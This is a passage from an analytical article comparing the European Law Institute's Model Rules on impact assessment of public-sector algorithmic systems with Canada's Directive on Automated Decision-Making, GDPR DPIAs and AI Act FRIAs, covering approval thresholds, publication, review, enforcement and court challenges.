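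In the 2023 text of the Directive, Level I and II systems need no special approval. A Level III system needs approval from the deputy head, the most senior civil servant in the department, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. The deputy head works for the institution that wants the system, so this is hardly an independent check, but it makes a senior person answerable for the decision. The Treasury Board's role gives ministers a veto from outside the department.

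Few systems are likely to need that veto, because the threshold is so high. On the scoring in use in May 2026, Level IV begins at about 127 of the 169 risk points, or at a raw score of about 150 if the department earns the 15% reduction for mitigation. A system with the maximum score on every impact question would fall well short of Level IV unless it also scored very high for its data, technology and project.

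A DPIA can also lead to a refusal. If the public authority finds that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, Article 36 of the GDPR requires it to consult the data protection regulator before the processing starts. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, and six more in complex cases. If the regulator thinks the processing would break the GDPR, it gives written advice and may use its other powers, including a ban on the processing. Member states may also require prior authorisation for processing in the public interest, including in social protection and public health. A country could therefore already require its ministry to obtain permission for the fraud model under data protection law.

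Under Article 36, the authority decides for itself whether a high risk remains, so it can avoid consultation by concluding that its safeguards are good enough. ELI's expert audit has the same weakness, except for systems listed as always high risk. Canada's points system is harder to manipulate in this way, although the department still supplies the answers.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

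Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some private ones to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system in an area listed in Annex III. The article exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. ELI's questionnaire, by contrast, includes a question on whether a system controls or influences transport, communications or energy.

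A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must describe the process in which the authority will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also set out the arrangements for human oversight and what the authority will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The authority need not discuss alternatives or show that using AI is proportionate. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier FRIA, including one by the provider, as long as the information is still up to date.

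The authority then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. Article 27 does not require the reporting authority to get permission or wait for an answer before using the system. In this respect, a FRIA is closer to ELI's report than to Canada's approvals at Levels III and IV.

The EU has postponed the duty. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to take effect three days later, according to a law firm's note, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 27 would have begun to apply only days after that. The official text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies.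 These delays mainly affect the companies that make AI systems, but the FRIA is in the same part of the Act as many of those companies' duties and was postponed with them.

Systems already in use come under the rules only after their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the ministry starts using its fraud model before December 2027 and does not change its design, it could go without a FRIA until August 2030.

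The EU has not yet changed Article 35 of the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would replace the national lists of processing that does or does not need a DPIA with one EU-wide list and introduce a common template, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the Parliament, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

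### One document for several duties

An EU ministry under the Model Rules could end up assessing its fraud model three times. Read side by side, the three texts overlap most on the description of the system and the risks to individuals:

| Subject | ELI report | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | System, its development, data and purpose | Processing and its purposes | Process of use, duration and frequency |
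| Performance | Yes | Only as part of necessity | No |
| Risks to individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes, by affected group |
| Society and environment | Yes | Not as such | Not as such |
| Authority's staff | Acceptance, skills and reliance | Not as such | Only through human oversight |
| Proportionality | Yes, with alternatives | Yes | No |
| Legality | All applicable law | Compliance with the GDPR | No separate statement |

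Article 3 of the Model Rules lets an authority use assessments made under other laws in place of parts of its own report. The authority must indicate which parts they replace, and the documents then become part of the report. The drafters had the DPIA and the checks in the draft AI Act in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a FRIA. They advised each legislature to identify overlaps in advance and left it to resolve any conflicts between the procedures.

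The AI omnibus has moved the EU closer to this approach. Under the original Article 27, a FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. The new wording lets the authority cross-reference the DPIA in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts. The Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, that allows both.

*Towards an Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) examines how such a tool could work. It compares the information that goes into a FRIA and a DPIA and identifies what the FRIA can reuse. It then divides the FRIA into five steps and considers what software could do at each.

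Reusing an earlier document saves work only if it covers what the later assessment requires. The ministry's DPIA might cover in detail who can open a claimant's file but omit the 350 honest people the model flags. Under Article 3, the ministry could still submit it as the section on individual rights. If the system is high-risk, the expert board should notice the gap, because it checks for completeness. A substantial-risk system has no board, so unless the supervisory authority investigates, the ministry's own officials may be the only people who compare the DPIA with what Article 6 requires.

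## Publication, review and enforcement

The Model Rules give nobody outside the ministry a veto over its fraud model. It therefore matters a great deal whether outsiders can read the assessment and what they can do if it is missing or badly done.

### What the public can read

An authority must publish its answers to the screening questionnaire online within two weeks, even if the result is low risk and no assessment follows. It does not have to explain the answers, though the European Law Institute suggests doing so when a system falls just below a threshold. Because the authority scores its own system, it helps that journalists and opposition politicians can see its answers. Systems on the exempt list skip the screening, so the authority need not publish anything about them.

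If a full assessment follows, the authority publishes the report. For a high-risk system, the report includes the expert audit and at least a summary of the public's comments. It stays online for as long as the authority uses the system and for at least a year afterwards, because people may still want to challenge past decisions. The supervisory authority keeps a public register of screening results, open consultations and reports. A small town could search the register for earlier assessments of software it is considering buying.

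Article 8 protects personal data, trade secrets, intellectual property and security information. The authority removes this information from its own report, but it must send the supervisory authority both versions, and people can request the unedited version under freedom of information law. The report must also explain how to access the source code and the training and test data, although the authority may refuse all access to protect its own legitimate interests or the supplier's. The drafters wanted authorities to weigh secrecy against transparency in each case, but they defined secrets loosely. Their comments count patents and registered trademarks as trade secrets, although both are on public record.

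Authorities that look for fraud or ration help have a reason to hide their criteria. *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making* (Gontarz, 2023) describes a Polish system, introduced in 2014, that sorted unemployed people into three profiles and offered those in the third no attractive form of help. The government kept the questionnaire and the algorithm secret because it feared that people would learn which answers to give. The campaign group Panoptykon eventually obtained the questions through a public information request and put them on its website. Under Article 8, the government could probably have withheld the scoring, but it would have had to publish an assessment of the system's effects on different groups.

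In Canada, a department must publish the final AIA in English and French on the federal Open Government Portal. This applies even to Level I systems, for which the Model Rules might require only the screening answers. However, an AIA contains less than an ELI report because it consists mostly of multiple-choice answers and short explanations. At Levels III and IV, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text also requires departments to publish a plain-language description of how the system works and what data it was trained on.

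The same text required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, unless it was sensitive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed dropping this requirement on the grounds that it applied to no other government source code. It has probably been dropped, because the Secretariat's 2026 guidance cites the subsection that used to contain it as the rule on access to suppliers' software.

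Canada's Directive does more than the Model Rules to inform the people whose cases a system handles. At Level II and above, the department must tell clients that a system will make or help make the decision, and it must give anyone refused a benefit an explanation that covers the system's role. The Model Rules require an authority to assess how well it can explain its decisions, but not to tell claimants that it uses a system, so a claimant would have to think of looking in the register to find out.

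The GDPR does not require anyone to publish a DPIA. In their 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection regulators only encouraged organisations to consider publishing a summary, especially where a public authority's processing affects the public. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires public bodies to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings and of any DPIA. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

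### Checking again after deployment

Article 14 requires the ministry to review the model when there are signs of a substantial negative impact that its report did not foresee, for example if the report predicted 350 false alarms for every 10,000 claims and officials start finding 900. The ministry must also review the model when it changes the software, the context or the staff in ways that might have such an impact. Even without these triggers, it must carry out a review after six months, unless it did one in the previous three months, and then every two years.

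The ministry publishes the amended report and sends it to the experts if they audited the first one. It does not have to consult the public again, because the drafters thought this excessive for changes that might be minor. If the review shows that a system once rated as a substantial risk is high risk, the authority must carry out the audit and consultation it skipped the first time. This reduces the incentive to choose the lower rating, although the authority again decides the rating itself.

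Canadian departments choose their own review schedule and must also update the AIA when a system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, operate in a fast-changing environment or fall into Level III or IV. The GDPR requires a review at least when the risk changes, and the AI Act requires an authority to update its FRIA when it considers the information out of date.

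The ELI Model Rules' fixed two-yearly reviews matter most when nothing seems to have changed, because they make an authority count a system's errors again. A fraud model can get worse while its code stays the same, for instance because more people take up irregular work and their claims no longer resemble those in the training data. An authority that waits for signs of trouble may never measure this decline, since honest people who undergo an extra inspection do not always complain.

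Canada has given more attention to the evidence a review needs. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct faults. Article 14 only requires the authority to monitor the system's use.

### Who can stop a system

The supervisory authority under the Model Rules can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, and can obtain information that Article 8 would otherwise protect. If the ministry's assessment is missing or improper, the authority first makes a recommendation, which may be to stop using the model. If the ministry refuses, the authority can ask a court to stop the ministry from using the model, or issue a binding order itself if the legislature has given it that power. The authority can overlook minor procedural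 errors that did not affect the outcome.

The supervisory authority cannot stop a system that the ministry assessed properly, and the Model Rules do not define "proper". A report that omits accuracy across groups is incomplete, so the authority could treat it as improper and seek a halt. But if the report shows that the model wrongly flags foreign parents three times as often as others, and the ministry judges this acceptable, the report may well be complete. Equality law or data protection law might still forbid the model, but the ELI rules would give the authority no power to enforce those laws. The gap would be smaller if a country followed the drafters' suggestion and gave the supervisory role to its data protection authority, which could also use its GDPR powers.

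People with a sufficient interest can complain to the supervisory authority, though some legal systems may require them to show that the system affects their rights. Non-governmental organisations that meet the legal requirements count as having such an interest. The European Law Institute gives the example of software that draws up land-use zones for a city, where an environmental group might want to object as well as the landowners. The supervisory authority normally has three months to give a reasoned decision. The complainant can then go to court if:

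- the supervisory authority rejected the complaint
- it did not decide in time
- the authority using the system ignored a recommendation to stop.

Under Article 16(3)(b), a parent whose benefit the ministry has stopped can also challenge that decision without first complaining to the supervisory authority, on the ground that the ministry never properly assessed the model behind it. This is probably the strongest incentive in the Model Rules to carry out an assessment, because skipping it would expose thousands of decisions to challenge. The Model Rules do not specify what happens if the parent wins, so national law would have to settle whether the court must annul the decision even when the ministry had calculated the benefit correctly.

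The GDPR gives regulators stronger powers when a case involves personal data. People can complain to the regulator or go directly to court, and can claim compensation. The regulator can ban unlawful processing however thorough the DPIA was. Breaches of the DPIA duty can lead to fines of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of turnover if that is more. Member states may exempt public bodies from fines, as Germany largely does. The Netherlands does not, and in 2022 its regulator fined the tax administration €3.7 million over a secret list of suspected fraudsters. Of that sum, €450,000 was because the administration waited more than a year before asking its data protection officer to advise on the risk assessment.

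The Model Rules contain no fines. The AI Act does, but its list of fines for specific duties, as passed in 2024, omits Article 27, so the penalty for not carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) depends on national law.

Outsiders have no comparable way to enforce Canada's Directive. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance, and a department that cannot meet a requirement asks an internal review board for an exception, according to the Government of Canada. The consequences of non-compliance under the Financial Administration Act and its accompanying framework range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's powers. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, which Bitar, Hall and Deshaies wrote for the 2022–23 review, reports that the Secretariat had not yet taken any disciplinary action over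 the Directive.

Departments must tell clients how to challenge a decision, and a Canadian court can review the decision itself. A missing AIA would probably not be enough for the client to win, because the Directive is internal policy, but a judge might take the omission into account.

The 2024 proposals would tighten internal control. Before each system goes into production, a senior official would have to send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the Directive, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview. The government has probably adopted the summary requirement, because the Secretariat's 2026 guidance refers to a second reporting duty under the same number that the proposals gave it.

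The ELI drafters' sources also included a stricter American proposal, Washington State's Senate Bill 5116. Introduced in 2021, the bill would have required public agencies to produce an "algorithmic accountability report" and let the public comment on it. It also contained the kind of substantive rules that the ELI team avoided, including bans on discriminatory systems and on fully automated final decisions about people's legal rights. The bill did not become law. Instead, the legislature funded a working group in its 2021 budget to study how the state should review and audit such systems.

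### Can a court review the system itself?

A benefit claimant normally challenges one decision in court, but the fault may be in software that handles everyone's claims. Gontarz compares two ways of dealing with this problem, the ELI model and English systemic review, in which a court judges whether the rules of a whole administrative scheme are fair. Systemic review goes back to a 2004 case brought by the Refugee Legal Centre.

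Systemic review of algorithms lets judges examine the original choice to build and use the system. They can also examine the data that goes in and the results that come out, even if nobody can fully explain the steps between. But claimants need new ways of gathering evidence, and judges need experts to explain it. The British judge Lord Sales has suggested a commission of experts to which courts could refer code.

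Polish administrative courts cannot carry out such a review, because they may examine only a closed list of acts, which with few exceptions leaves out government policies and secondary legislation. An administrative court can annul a decision based on the wrong data about an applicant, but it cannot strike down the system that produced the decision. The Constitutional Tribunal can review the legislation behind a system, and in 2018 it found the rules on collecting data for the unemployment profiles unconstitutional. Gontarz thinks Poland would have to amend its constitution to give administrative courts the power that English courts have.

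The ELI model seems to avoid the problem. Experts examine the assessment before deployment, and the supervisory authority later issues a formal decision on any dispute. A Polish court could review that decision even though it mostly considers only documents. Gontarz concludes that the court's role should be "limited to examining the decisions of the Supervisory Body".

That is narrower than what the Model Rules provide. Under Article 16(3)(b), the parent in the earlier example could go straight to court, and the judges would have to decide for themselves whether the ministry's assessment was proper. This is easy if there is no assessment, but a long report on a trained model would raise the technical questions that Gontarz hoped to leave to experts. For a substantial-risk system, the judges would also have no expert audit to rely on.

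Elsewhere in the article, Gontarz accepts that people could also challenge individual decisions and an authority's continued use of a system, so the conclusion makes most sense if it refers only to challenges to a system as a whole. In any case, Article 16(3)(b) would not make Polish courts work like English ones. Polish courts would consider only whether the ministry had assessed the system properly, and the case would concern only the decision before them.

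The Model Rules fill only part of the gap in countries where courts cannot review whole schemes, although Gontarz writes that they seem to fill it. In Poland, being a single mother was sometimes enough to put a person in the third profile. If the ministry had described this openly in a complete report, the supervisory authority would have had to reject a complaint about the assessment, and a court would have had to uphold the rejection. An English court could have considered whether the scheme itself was unfair.

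### What Canadian departments have published

By the time of the third review, departments had published five AIAs in about three years. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the Directive at the Treasury Board Secretariat, offered several explanations: the Directive did not cover older systems, the pandemic had taken up staff, and many institutions might not have known about the duty. According to Kaye, the number had risen to 22 by August 2024, and nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department.

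Twenty-two is a small number for about 97 institutions, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody has published a count of the systems that should have had an AIA. The Government of Canada (2025) released its first register of AI systems that November. Officials could not compile it from published AIAs alone and, according to the OECD, also drew on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. This is partly because the register includes tools outside the Directive's scope, such as an assistant that answers public servants' questions about travel expenses. Between January and March 2026, the government consulted the public on improving the register, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

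Departments may have published some AIAs after the systems were already in use. Until 2023 the Directive set no deadline for publication, and Bitar and colleagues warned that a department could wait until a system had been running for a long time. The ArriveCAN travel app is a possible example. Canada began requiring fully vaccinated travellers to submit proof of vaccination through the app in July 2021, but the Government of Canada portal lists 27 October as the release date of the AIA for the feature that recognised those proofs. If the feature was working from the start, its AIA came out nearly four months later. The 2023 amendment requires departments to publish the AIA before a system goes into production.

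It is harder to judge whether the assessments are complete. The Employment Insurance assessment was thin, but more recent entries may be fuller. The Government of Canada's August 2025 entry on facial recognition in the passport programme lists gender-based analysis and peer review among its keywords. Kaye (2025), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, writes that finding out whether the questionnaire and its scoring work as intended would take a more robust assessment.

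This record is a warning for any legislature that adopts the Model Rules, because Canadian departments were slow to produce AIAs, and ELI reports take much more work. But Canada has no independent body that could have gone to court over a missing AIA, so its experience cannot show how departments would behave if there were such a body.

Some immigration lawyers have found the published AIAs useful. William Tao, who practises in British Columbia, told Kaye that the AIAs are the main public source of information on the systems that affect his clients, which can influence whether someone may work in Canada or has to live apart from a spouse. Tao has criticised the AIA process, but was surprised when the immigration department published its gender-based analysis of a tool for sorting young people's work permit applications. He and other lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, country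 of origin and medical requests affect how the tool categorises applicants.

The gender-based analysis was the revealing document, but the 2023 text of Canada's Directive requires departments only to complete it, not to publish it. Lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. The Model Rules would require an authority to publish comparable information in its report, unless it counted as secret. They would also let an applicant use a defective report to challenge a refusal in court. The risk of a challenge could make officials more thorough or lead them to write only as much as their lawyers require. Canada's experience cannot show which would happen, because its departments have not had to write AIAs with that risk in mind.
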